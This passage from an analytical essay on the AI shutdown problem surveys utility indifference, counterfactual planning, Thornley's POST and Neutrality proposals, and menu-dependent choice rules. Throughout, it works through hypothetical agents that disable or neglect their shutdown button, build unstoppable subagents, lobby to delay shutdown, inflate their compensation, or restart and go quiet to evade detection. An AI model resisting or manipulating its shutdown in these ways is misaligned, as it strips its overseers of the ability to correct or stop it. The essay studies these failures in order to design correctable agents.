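payment for action a = expected value of a's results if nobody presses − expected value of a's results if people press.

The agent's ordinary goal determines value in the first term, and its shutdown goal determines value in the second. The agent receives this payment on top of whatever its shutdown goal gives it. Whether or not people press, an action is then worth its expected value if nobody does. In the original example, Leave is worth 10 and Prevent and Cause are worth 9 each, so the agent would give up nothing to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when people press, because the payment is fixed by then and only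 the shutdown goal can affect its choice.

Until someone presses the shutdown button, this agent behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody ever will. Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in the design, and both follow from this behavior.

### Neglecting the button

Someone who is certain that nobody will use a button has no reason to maintain it. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that stops the machines on command gives a value of 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 if people do. Software without a stop command is slightly quicker to write and gives 10.1 if nobody presses the button, but −1,000 if people press it and the machines keep going. The payment after a press is 10 for the safe software and 1,010.1 for the unsafe software, which brings the totals to 10 and 10.1, the same as without a press. The agent therefore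 writes the unsafe software, because it gets 0.1 more whether or not people press the button.

These numbers are invented, but Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent will take any gain in ordinary value, however small, even if it badly damages shutdown. By the same reasoning, the agent won't give up any ordinary value to repair a broken button or to build subagents that obey it. The agent no longer gains from resisting a press, but it is now compensated for anything that makes the press ineffective. Soares and colleagues see this as a conflict between two of their requirements, since an agent cannot give up ordinary value to preserve its shutdown behaviour and otherwise act exactly as its ordinary goal recommends.

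Holtman's simulated factory shows similar neglect. In one run, the agent can give up one car early on to stop a process that will later destroy its ability to make electric cars. The agent without a payment for the button press does this, but the agent with the payment doesn't, and it later stands idle because people want only electric cars from it. In another run, the agent with the payment improves its petrol production line just before the press and never uses the improvement.

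Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent could not achieve a minimum amount under its after-press goal. The agent then protects its ability to make electric cars and avoids building a second petrol factory that it cannot stop. But the penalty does not prevent it from building an unstoppable subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the after-press goal counts only finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer subagents that they can redirect, since their own plans may change. That would help only if the agent told the subagent to stop after a press, which it has no reason to do when its goal ignores engines.

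### Arranging a press after bad news

The other fault is that the agent can gain by controlling when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which raises the expected value without a press to 10. The agent builds the arm because the payment then gives it 10 after tails as well.

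The agent now cares about which events coincide with a press, rather than whether people press the button. If it could arrange a press whenever it lost a gamble, the odds would make no difference, and it would choose a one-in-a-million chance of 20 over a certain 10. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that people press the button. If people tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency.

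Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might remove this fault. Later versions largely do so by calculating the payment when the button is pressed, based on the agent's situation at that moment. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define such a payment for an agent that switches goals at a set time. It is the best value the agent could still have achieved under the old goal, minus the value it expects under the new one. The first term is a maximum over the agent's remaining options, so this payment also changes with the menu. They prove that the agent acts optimally for the old goal before the switch and for the new goal afterwards.

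In one example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to people who have one. If the robot's reward is the sum of its rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. If it receives the corrective payment when it moves from the door to the bar, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

Holtman uses a similar payment for a button that people may press at any time. After tails, the best the agent could still achieve is 0, so having an arm press the button earns it nothing. In a simulation, the agent could bet one step's production on double or nothing, and the bet came with a free arm that pressed the button after a loss. An agent with a payment modelled on the earlier design took the bet even when its chance of winning was only 0.3. An agent with the later payment sensibly refused at 0.4 and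 accepted at 0.6. However, it accepted the arm along with the bet because it was indifferent to a press. Holtman's remedy is to offer the same bet without the arm and make the arm take a lot of resources to build.

### Routes around the button

The payment addresses the agent's behavior at the button, but the agent may be able to avoid reaching that point. Carey studies a robot that is learning what a human values and has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, but the faulty robot calculates its value as either 2 or 54. A safe action is worth 1. If the robot has to stop when told to, the human can ask for the safe action and then for shutdown. A robot without the error performs the safe action, and a faulty one shuts down. The human gets 0.9 on average.

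Carey also adds a detour around the button, where the human can stop the robot. A large fixed reward for shutting down keeps the faulty robot from taking the detour, but it also makes the sound robot shut itself down, so the human gains nothing. Carey then sets the shutdown reward equal to the reward the robot would expect if it reached the button and carried on. If the detour slightly lowers the robot's reward, the robot goes to the button and the human can stop it. If the detour slightly raises its reward, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts, the robot takes the detour. The disaster then happens in 5% of cases and lowers the human's average by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the other cases.

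Carey calls this a very naive version of indifference, but the more general version from Soares and colleagues has the same weakness. It removes the agent's interest in the button press itself but leaves every other reason for tampering with the button. Holtman tested this by changing how many cars the factory made while the agent pressed or disabled its button. When the number fell by 2%, the agent left the button alone. When it stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and when it rose by 1%, the agent either pressed the button or disabled it.

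Holtman therefore relies on engineering to make tampering difficult. For example, the agent could keep its ordinary goal only while it receives regular signed messages from a control centre, and people could "press the button" by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. The precaution is sensible, but it depends on people correctly judging how difficult tampering would be for an agent that may be more capable than they are.

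### Protecting the payment

An agent might also change the part of itself that calculates the payment. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that their version is not stable, because an agent that deleted the corrective payment would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the payment but also a small interest in the new goal before the switch. When Holtman cut the payment by a tenth for a similar reason, the agent stopped building unstoppable subagents but began to lobby a little.

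Holtman argues that part of the problem comes from Soares and colleagues modelling the agent's goals as outside the world, where nothing can alter them. If the goals are part of the world, the agent has a reason to protect them, including the part that governs its behaviour after the button is pressed. Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, the agent follows its ordinary goal before the press and its after-press goal from then on. One condition is that the agent can preserve its reward function, but someone may give it a reason not to. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent gave up the payment in return for six petrol cars and then lobbied to delay the press. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it took 5,006 cars to get the agent to give up the payment. The penalty also makes the agent easier to blackmail, since it would then give up two cars to avert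 even a barely credible threat to alter its reward function.

The agent may also find a way to inflate the payment. One term in the payment subtracts what an imagined agent with only the after-press goal would achieve. Holtman found that the real agent would build a device to detect the imagined one and sabotage its production. The device never affects the real agent, whose reward function is different, but it lowers the amount subtracted. The real agent then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the larger payment sooner. Holtman removed this incentive by changing the calculation so that the device cannot tell the two agents apart.

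*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a further problem, which arises when people can replace the agent's goal as well as stop it. The payment compensates the agent for what it could have achieved by ignoring the new goal. In one simulation, people who saw the agent ignore their instructions would eventually attack the factory and disable its petrol-car production. This imagined attack lowers the payment below what the agent gains by making petrol cars undisturbed before the change, so the agent lobbied to delay the new goal when its lobbying was moderately effective. It did not do so when its lobbying was very effective, because in the imagined future it could have talked people out of the attack.

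Other methods avoid compensating the agent for a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent whose goal depends on whether an event would have happened if it had followed some default policy. The agent cannot change what would have happened, so it has no reason to manipulate the event. But with a shutdown button, the agent would be obeying a hypothetical press, and they say the method does not suit cases where people want actual control. They also show that an agent that gets a constant reward whenever some event happens acts as if the event were impossible, provided it cannot influence the event. If it can, as with most buttons, the constant is a fixed shutdown reward, which may be too low or too high.

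*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an agent that finds the best action in a model that deliberately differs from the real world, then performs that action in the real world. If the button does nothing in the model, the agent has no reason to prevent or cause a press, and there is no compensating reward for it to inflate. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, so developers would still have to give it such a reason.

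## Choice rules that take account of options already turned down

Thornley's proposal keeps Option Set Independence and gives up Completeness. Developers would train the agent to have a preferential gap between any two lives of different lengths, so that it has no preference about when people shut it down. But an agent with preferential gaps can make a series of trades that leaves it with a worse option than one it gave up, and the usual remedies make its choices depend on earlier menus.

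### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown after the same number of timesteps, but no preference between any two that end after different numbers. Preferences are defined by behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X from a menu of only those two, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each.

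A person with a preferential gap between two options will usually come to prefer one of them if either changes enough. Thornley has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint ice cream, but would take the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. A POST-agent never loses a preferential gap between two lives, however much better one of them becomes.

The Second Theorem allows the fact-finding agent at most 6 ties among its 36 mixed pairs, but this limit no longer holds without Completeness. A POST-agent can have preferential gaps in all 36 pairs and still always prefer three facts to two when the lives are equally long. These preferences don't depend on which other options are on the menu.

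POST does not require the agent to have good preferences among lives of the same length, so even an agent that cared only about making paperclips could satisfy it. Thornley therefore expects POST to be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, whose content depends on what people want. Such an aversion would, for example, have to rule out avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user but not by satisfying the user. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents towards POST by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length.

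### Trading down

In an invented example, A+ is a life that ends early with 3 facts discovered, A is one that ends early with 2, and B is one that ends late with 2. The agent prefers A+ to A and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A+, and someone offers it B in exchange. It may accept, because it has no preference between the two. The same person then offers A in exchange for B, and it may accept for the same reason. If it decides each trade by tossing a fair coin, it has a one in four chance of ending up with A, which is worse than what it started with.

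Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes this money pump from those that exploit cyclic preferences. Cyclic preferences require an agent to accept each trade, whereas incomplete preferences only permit it, so an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid the loss without acting against any preference. The worry for safety is that a capable agent will notice the danger and protect itself by filling the gaps in its preferences. It would then have preferences between lives of different lengths, and therefore a reason to interfere with its shutdown button.

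### Remembering what was on offer

Under Thornley's remedy, sometimes called the Caprice Rule, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up A+ for B will then refuse to swap B for A, though it could accept A if it had held B from the start.

Petersen proposes a rule for whole plans called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which builds on the philosopher Richard Bradley's Strong Maximality. Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option that is worse than another on the menu, and then any option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Under Petersen's version, the agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now and was not strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. At the second trade, A and B are both acceptable when compared with each other, but A was worse than A+ at the start, so the agent keeps B.

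If the agent knows which choices lie ahead, this rule never leads it to an outcome that is worse than another it could have reached. Petersen proves this for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, and for a sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. Under uncertainty, only the proof for the first agent requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Neither proof needs full Transitivity, only that no cycle of weak preferences contain a strict one. A sophisticated agent that follows ordinary Strong Maximality, which ignores options already turned down, can still miss a sure gain.

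A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and keeps to it. It can plan to end up with A+ or with B, but it has no reason to plan for A. Thornley relies on resolute choice in the 2025 paper. Some philosophers consider it irrational because they think a preference between two options should not depend on the past. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to an engineer, who needs to know only that an agent can make a plan and stick to it.

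### Past menus and present menus

All of these remedies violate Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that an agent's choice at any point should depend only on what it can still reach. An agent offered A and B may take either if it has not turned down any options before, but it takes B if it has already given up A+.

Max Harms, who has proposed a different design for agents that accept correction, suggested to Thornley that Thornley's proposal also gives up something like independence from unused alternatives. Thornley replied that it gives up Decision-Tree Separability, which is a different condition from Option Set Independence. He thought it might be hard to train agents that keep violating Option Set Independence, but did not expect the same difficulty with Decision-Tree Separability.

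The two conditions are logically distinct, because an agent can violate either one alone. The stallholder who switches from tea to sandwiches when ice cream becomes available violates Option Set Independence, but need not care what the supplier offered yesterday. The agent with gaps in its preferences prefers A+ to A on every menu and never ranks B against either. Only its choice between A and B varies, depending on its history.

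The distinction is less clear if preference means reliable choice, as it does in Thornley's definition. After giving up A+, the agent reliably chooses B over A, so by that definition it prefers B to A. The agent satisfies Option Set Independence only if the definition applies only to choices with no earlier offers. If you count everything the agent has been offered as one menu, A+ is a decoy that determines the choice between A and B.

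Within a single menu, though, the choices of an agent with gaps depend less on the other options than a minimax regret agent's do. If the agent follows Strong Maximality and has transitive preferences, an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed. Adding an option can still rule out only one of two acceptable options. If A+ joins a menu of A and B, the agent rules out A but not B, because A+ is better than A.

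Options the agent has already turned down can also give it a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose it gave up A+ for B and is now heading for a late shutdown. People then decide to switch it off early, which would leave it with A. It can prevent this by giving up one fact, which would leave it with B−, a life that ends late with 1 fact. An agent with no history would lack a preference between A and B−. But this agent has turned down A+, which is better than A but not better than B−, so the Caprice Rule requires it to choose B−. It therefore reliably gives up a fact to delay its shutdown, because of an option that is no longer available.

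A planner that had foreseen the early shutdown could have decided at the outset to take B and accept A if people pressed the button. For choices the agent did not foresee, Petersen extends the rule so that the agent avoids anything worse than an option it knew it could have had. In this case, the extended rule gives the same answer as the Caprice Rule. The ease of training that Thornley expects therefore depends on developers checking both whether the agent avoids bad trades and what its memory of refused offers makes it do at the button.

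### Trammelling

In 2023 the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences play strictly dominated strategies, which leave them worse off by their own standards than some alternative would. Petersen says their argument assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps some default option unless it prefers another. An agent that plans further ahead and follows Dynamic Strong Maximality avoids dominated strategies. The remaining question is whether the rule does this by gradually filling the gaps in the agent's preferences, an effect known as "trammelling".

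Petersen's answer depends on what the agent knows. If the agent knows what choices lie ahead, or has probabilities for them, Petersen argues on conceptual grounds, in work with Eric Chen, that there is no trammelling. For example, a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might set off towards the hay. You can then predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water.

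An agent may also come across choices it had never considered. Petersen proves that if these bring no new outcomes, its choice among the outcomes it originally found acceptable stays open. If they do bring new outcomes, some gaps can close in practice. For example, the agent that gave up A+ for B must refuse A if it unexpectedly gets the chance to take it. But if the outcomes fall into classes, such that the agent can compare two outcomes exactly when they are in the same class, its choice is guaranteed to stay open among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For a POST-agent that can compare all lives of the same length, each length is a class, so at least one outcome of each length stays open.

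Wentworth replied that this result is about which plans were permissible before the agent started, whereas what matters for shutdown is what the agent does. On Wentworth's reading of the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the beginning and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling would happen at the first moment. The agent might pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from changing that.

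Petersen answered that the permissible plans show what the agent does not mind choosing between. An agent that finds both an early and a late shutdown permissible does not mind moving probability from one to the other, which is what Thornley's proposal requires. Petersen agreed that this is not sufficient and that further conditions must determine how the agent treats its shutdown button.

Another participant raised a harder case, in which the agent must choose between A and B and knows that it can later exchange B for A+. Since A+ is better than A, an agent that foresees the exchange reliably starts with B, although it cannot compare A with B. Petersen pointed out that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B, but its first choice is still predictable. If the button is unpressed in A and A+ and pressed in B, the agent reliably chooses the press so that it can later switch to A+. The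 participant imagined an agent that arranges to restart under more favourable conditions and then goes quiet to avoid detection.

Dynamic Strong Maximality therefore protects the agent from bad trades, but it does not stop the agent from interfering with the button. In the same exchange, Wentworth gave the test for this: will the agent ever spend resources to change whether the button is pressed? Thornley's derivation is meant to show that it will not.

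### Ignoring the chances of different lengths

A POST-agent chooses at random between lives of different lengths. Thornley argues that this wouldn't lead it to resist shutdown about half the time, because a competent agent never faces a choice between definite lengths. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could ever change its mind, and it would accept absurd bets against that length. So it must treat every length as possible whatever it does. Resisting shutdown might give a 1% chance of early shutdown and allowing it a 99% chance, but both lengths are possible either way, and an agent can have preferences between lotteries of this kind.

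To work out those preferences, Thornley first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries with the same possible trajectory lengths. He then assumes that an agent that lacks a preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to make some of them likelier. If an ice cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you would not bribe the staff to bias the spin. Together these premises give a condition called Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

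Thornley's example is an agent that wants paperclips and can allow shutdown or resist it at a cost of one paperclip.

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists the shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately at each length, finds that Allow yields one more paperclip both times, and allows it.

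The agent will leave the shutdown button alone if interfering makes it worse off at some length and better off at none, however small the loss. This doesn't hold when the agent loses nothing by interfering, as in the shutdown-influencing state of the First Theorem, where Prevent, Leave and Cause tie at every length. Thornley's agent chooses at random among options when it disprefers none of them to another, so it would sometimes choose Prevent. Thornley replies that resisting almost always involves some loss, because the agent could have used the same resources to pursue its goals.

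There are exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site, although a second button elsewhere would deal with this. It might also take surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips if it resists and survives than if it is left alone.

Neutrality is silent when one option is better for a short life and the other for a long one. Thornley fills this in with a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Let Xᵢ be what option X gives if the life has length i, and let uᵢ be the agent's utility function for lives of that length. The agent then chooses X over Y whenever

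Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ).

An expected-utility agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option, but the neutral agent leaves these probabilities out.

The proof needs a common scale for the utilities of lives of different lengths. Developers could set one by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable pairs of lotteries, so that, for instance, a dollar earned in a short life counts as much as a dollar earned in a long one.

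1. Take a lottery Z with an equal chance of each length, which gives 2 in a short life and 6 in a long one. By Neutrality the agent prefers X to Z, because X is better in a short life and no worse in a long one.
2. Because the chances in Z are equal, the common scale lets you move utility from one length to the other without affecting how much the agent likes the lottery. Move 3.5 from the long life to the short one. The result, Z*, gives 5.5 and 2.5, and the agent is indifferent between Z and Z*.
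3. Z* beats Y at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Z* to Y.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y.

The argument did not use the chances of a short life under X and Y. These numbers are invented, but the general proof works the same way.

Neutrality+ ranks every pair of options that share their possible lengths. Thornley points out that a deployed agent would therefore have complete preferences over everything it could actually choose. The gaps in the agent's preferences matter during training, where they produce an agent that ignores how its actions affect the length of its life. Its score for an option depends neither on the rest of the menu nor on past offers. The agent that gave up a fact to delay its shutdown would now compare giving up the fact with keeping it at each length, and would keep it. Menu dependence helps to preserve the gaps, but a ranking that is the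 same on every menu protects the shutdown button.

This also avoids a fault of utility indifference, which makes an agent act as if nobody will ever press its shutdown button. A neutral agent acts as if it cannot change the chance of a press, but it still cares what happens after one. In the earlier choice between two pieces of software for a building site, a neutral agent that cared about accidents would count the loss of 1,000 after a press, so it would write the version that stops on command.

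The agent still has an incentive to arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed after bad news. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent has earned 2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent will earn nothing more before a late shutdown. If it lands the other way, people will probably shut the agent down early, but it would earn another 3 if it survived. The agent can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown in this second case. This cuts the overall chance of early shutdown from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises the expected value of a long life from 2.5 to about 3.3, because more of the long lives now include the extra 3. The value of a short life stays at 2, so a neutral agent builds the robot.

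Wentworth had predicted something similar, with an agent trying to cause a press where that would be relatively good for it and to prevent one where staying on would be better. Thornley expects little trouble in practice, because an agent that has not bound itself in advance will not resist once it sees the coin, and binding itself uses resources. But a tiny loss is not enough to deter the agent here, as it is at the button itself. If both lengths count equally, the agent builds the robot whenever doing so loses it less than about 0.42.

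### When a longer life would be useful

A neutral agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next timestep, with a small chance of shutdown in between. Taking the money now gives $1 whether or not shutdown comes, for a total of $2 across the two cases. Waiting gives $0 if shutdown comes and $3 if it doesn't, for a total of $3, so the agent waits.

The neutral agent does worse when its choices affect how long it runs. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running at the next timestep, it will earn another $100. The chance of early shutdown is 1% after honest work and 99% after theft, so honest work brings in $100 on average and theft brings in $3. The neutral agent still steals, because theft brings in a dollar more if it is shut down early and a dollar more if it isn't.

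Thorstad makes this objection in general terms, comparing the agent to someone who reasons that not paying their taxes will leave them a little richer whether or not they go to jail. In the training environments of Cullen and colleagues, agents move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that gives them extra time. In Thorstad's example, there are two coins, the game lasts two timesteps, and the button adds three more. An ordinary agent would often learn to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent randomises between the short game and the long one, and would do so however many coins the extra time made available. Cullen and colleagues score usefulness by comparing an agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length, so both agents get the maximum score. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs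 from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

In one version of the tax argument, someone declines to pay $10 to protect a car, although paying would make a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that this is a mistake only if the person prefers an intact windscreen to the $10, and a POST-agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. The agent is therefore not inconsistent, but its user still loses the money.

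Thornley has better replies on performance. The agent ignores only changes in when it receives the shutdown signal, so it still takes care to avoid other kinds of harm. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot that is certain to be shut down at the fifth timestep will wait for a gap in the traffic and earn 3, rather than cross at once with an even chance of earning 4 or being wrecked and earning nothing. When a neutral agent does something reckless, such as stealing, people can shut it down and retrain it to count theft as a loss.

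This is a reasonable exchange where people control the button, because they can give a useful agent a longer life by not pressing it. In Thorstad's grid, the agent makes that decision. The performance loss is hardest to avoid when the agent knows something its operators don't. Suppose switching it off now would ruin a batch of vaccine, and it could pause its work for a second to warn them. If the warning's only effect would be to make a later shutdown more likely, a neutral agent will not pause even for that second. Developers who wanted the warning would have to make the agent value keeping its operators informed in lives of every length.

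## A rule of choosing the middle option, and what redescribing the options does

The rules so far depend on the menu because of how they measure value or remember past offers. Good manners can also make people's choices depend on the menu. A guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will pick a small slice over a medium one, but will pick the medium slice if a large one is also available. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

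Bossert and Suzumura (2008) discuss two more of Sen's examples in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. In one, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, although she would take one if there were two, because then she wouldn't be taking the last. In the other, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers cocaine as well.

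The tea example need not violate Option Set Independence. The guest learns something about the house from the offer of cocaine, and so expects different results from going there for tea. Similarly, an agent that finds an unlocked panel for disabling its shutdown button might infer that its operators are testing it, and so expect different results from Leave. In Thornley's framework the agent's beliefs determine its lotteries, so Leave would give a different lottery. The cake and apple examples are harder to explain this way, because the guest learns nothing about the other items from the extra one.

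### Choosing the middle press probability

The guest's manners suggest a rule for the button, which is to choose the option with the median press probability on the menu. Leave's press probability is always between those of Prevent and Cause, so an agent following this rule chooses Leave whether it prefers running or shutdown, and however much it would gain by interfering. For example, it chooses Leave when Prevent, Leave and Cause have press probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 1.

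The economists Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu analysed the choice of the median option. Nick Baigent and Gaertner analysed a version of the cake rule, under which a person takes the second-best option unless several tie for best, in which case they may take any of those. The table applies these rules to invented menus for an agent that prefers running and loses nothing by interfering. In every menu, Leave has a press probability of 0.2.

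| Press probabilities on the menu | Median option | Never the uniquely best | Leave as the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 1 | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Leave |
| 0, 0, 0.2, 1 | 0 or Leave | 0 | Leave |
| 0.2, 1 | Leave or 1 | 1 | Leave |

On the second menu, the agent can block the button completely, block it half the time or leave it alone. Leaving it alone is now at one end of the menu, so both menu-dependent rules select blocking it half the time. On the third menu, the agent has two equally good ways to block the button. The cake rule lets a polite guest take one of two equally large slices, so it also lets the agent use one of these two methods. On the last menu, the agent cannot prevent a press. Leaving the button alone is then its single best option, so the cake rule makes it cause a press.

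The median also depends on how you count options. If cutting a cable with the left arm and cutting it with the right arm count as separate options, the median moves towards Prevent. A developer could avoid this by using the midpoint between the lowest and highest press probabilities. On a menu that runs from 0 to 1, the midpoint is 0.5, and Leave is the closest of the original three options. But if the agent can also drop hints that raise the chance of a press to 0.5, it will do that. The seed-bank agent that followed minimax regret did the same when the stakes were equal, since the midpoint rule and minimax regret always agree in that case.

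Bossert and Suzumura criticise the cake rule, and their criticism also applies to the button. Suppose a basket holds one apple and one orange, and the guest prefers apples. Taking the orange is not especially polite, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges. Manners require leaving something that other people want, and taking the guest's own second choice only sometimes does this. Likewise, the reason for an agent to choose Leave is that it keeps the decision with people, regardless of its position on the menu.

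### Naming Leave as the default

Developers could name Leave directly. The agent would rank every option that leaves the button alone above every option that does not, and use its ordinary goals to choose within each group. It would choose Leave on all four menus in the table.

This ranking is the same on every menu, so the agent satisfies Option Set Independence. It escapes the First Theorem by violating Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. To see why, suppose the agent prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave) and satisfies the theorem's other conditions.

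1. Since f is smaller than g, Better Chances implies that the agent prefers f·P(Leave) + (1 − f)·U(Leave) to g·P(Leave) + (1 − g)·U(Leave), which is what Leave actually gives.
2. The agent prefers what Leave gives to what Prevent gives, which is f·P(Prevent) + (1 − f)·U(Prevent).
3. By Transitivity, it prefers f·P(Leave) + (1 − f)·U(Leave) to f·P(Prevent) + (1 − f)·U(Prevent).

The two lotteries in step 3 have the same chance of a press and the same results afterwards. They differ only in whether the agent tried to prevent a press, so the agent must care about that. Naming Leave as the default therefore gives the agent an aversion to interfering.

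An agent that maximises expected utility will choose not to interfere with the button only if its aversion to interfering outweighs the expected gain. If running is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0 and Prevent cuts the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0, the agent must count having interfered as a loss of more than 2. If people would press with probability 0.9, the loss must be more than 9. If running is worth 1,000, even a 0.2 chance of a press requires a loss of more than 200. The required aversion therefore grows with the chance that people will press the button and with how much the agent gains by stopping them.

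### Putting the menu into the description

Bossert and Suzumura reconcile Sen's examples with a fixed ranking. In their theory, a norm is a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an option the person may not take from it. The person then chooses the best of the permitted options. The dinner guest's list forbids taking the last apple, and she otherwise follows her liking for apples. Sen had similarly described, in a 1997 article, people who first restrict themselves to a permissible part of the menu.

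The theory can also describe the median rule, with a list that forbids every option except the median. In fact, it can describe any choice rule, because Bossert and Suzumura require only that a list leave at least one option. They do not suggest that every such list would be good.

The philosopher John Broome raised the same problem for Transitivity. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Broome's example of Maurice, who has cyclic preferences. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. The cycle disappears if staying at home as a coward counts as a different outcome from staying at home without being one.

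But redescribing outcomes can remove any cycle. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Yet Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, and likes it when the alternative is Renault. His preferences form a cycle unless "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" counts as a separate outcome. If everyone may redescribe outcomes like this, Transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

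The same method works on menu-dependent rules:

1. Replace each option x on a menu M with "x, chosen from M".
2. No option now appears on more than one menu, so the agent can never rank the same two options differently on two menus.
3. Give each redescribed option a score of 1 if the agent would choose it and 0 otherwise. The agent now always maximises a fixed score.

For the agent that chooses the median, "Leave, when the alternatives were 0 and 1" scores 1 and "Leave, when the alternatives were 0 and 0.1" scores 0.

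The agent now satisfies Option Set Independence, but decision theorists can no longer use the condition to predict its choices on one menu from its choices on another. If a guest prefers a medium slice to a small one when those are the only two, the condition normally implies that she will not prefer the small one when there are more. Once the description of each slice includes the menu, her choice from one menu implies nothing about her choice from any other. Some comparisons also become impossible. Nobody can offer her just the small slice and "the medium slice as the second largest", because the medium slice would then be the largest. Similarly, developers who tested an agent with Prevent and Leave could infer nothing about its choice from a menu that also included Cause.

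Broome responds that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but Filipović objects that it is often unclear what else is. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit them. You can't say whether that feeling makes staying at home a different outcome without deciding whether Maurice may rationally care about it.

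Broome's test is also the wrong one for designing an agent. Thornley uses the term "constructive decision theory" for the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. This study needs descriptions that help developers predict what an agent will do, whether or not a rational person would draw the same distinctions.

### One behaviour, two conditions

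Thornley's framework also allows a milder redescription. A trajectory includes the states that the agent passes through, and the menu can normally be inferred from them. The agent that chooses the median can therefore be described as having one fixed ranking of trajectories, which places having taken the middle action above having taken one of the extremes. Under this description, the agent satisfies Option Set Independence but violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because it prefers a trajectory in which it chose Leave to one that differs only in that it chose Prevent.

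You can also do the opposite and describe outcomes only by whether people end up pressing the button. Take the agent with Leave as its default. If people would press with probability 0.2 when left alone, and the agent could lower this to 0.1 or 0, it chooses 0.2. If they would press with probability 0.1, and the agent could raise this to 0.2 or 1, it chooses 0.1. Its preference between 0.1 and 0.2 reverses between the two menus, so under this description it violates Option Set Independence.

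So the same behaviour can count as escaping the First Theorem through either condition. The agent that chooses the median still takes the half-measure when the probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, however we describe it. Developers need to know what the agent does on menus like that one, including those they have not tested.

Filipović would give up redescribing the options and accept that requirements such as Transitivity hold in some domains and not in others. This suits an engineer, who might want an agent to satisfy Option Set Independence when it decides which facts to look for and to violate it when it decides what to do about the shutdown button. But the agent would then have to recognise which of its choices concern the button. An agent trained to be averse to interfering with the button has the same difficulty.

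### Too narrow or too weak

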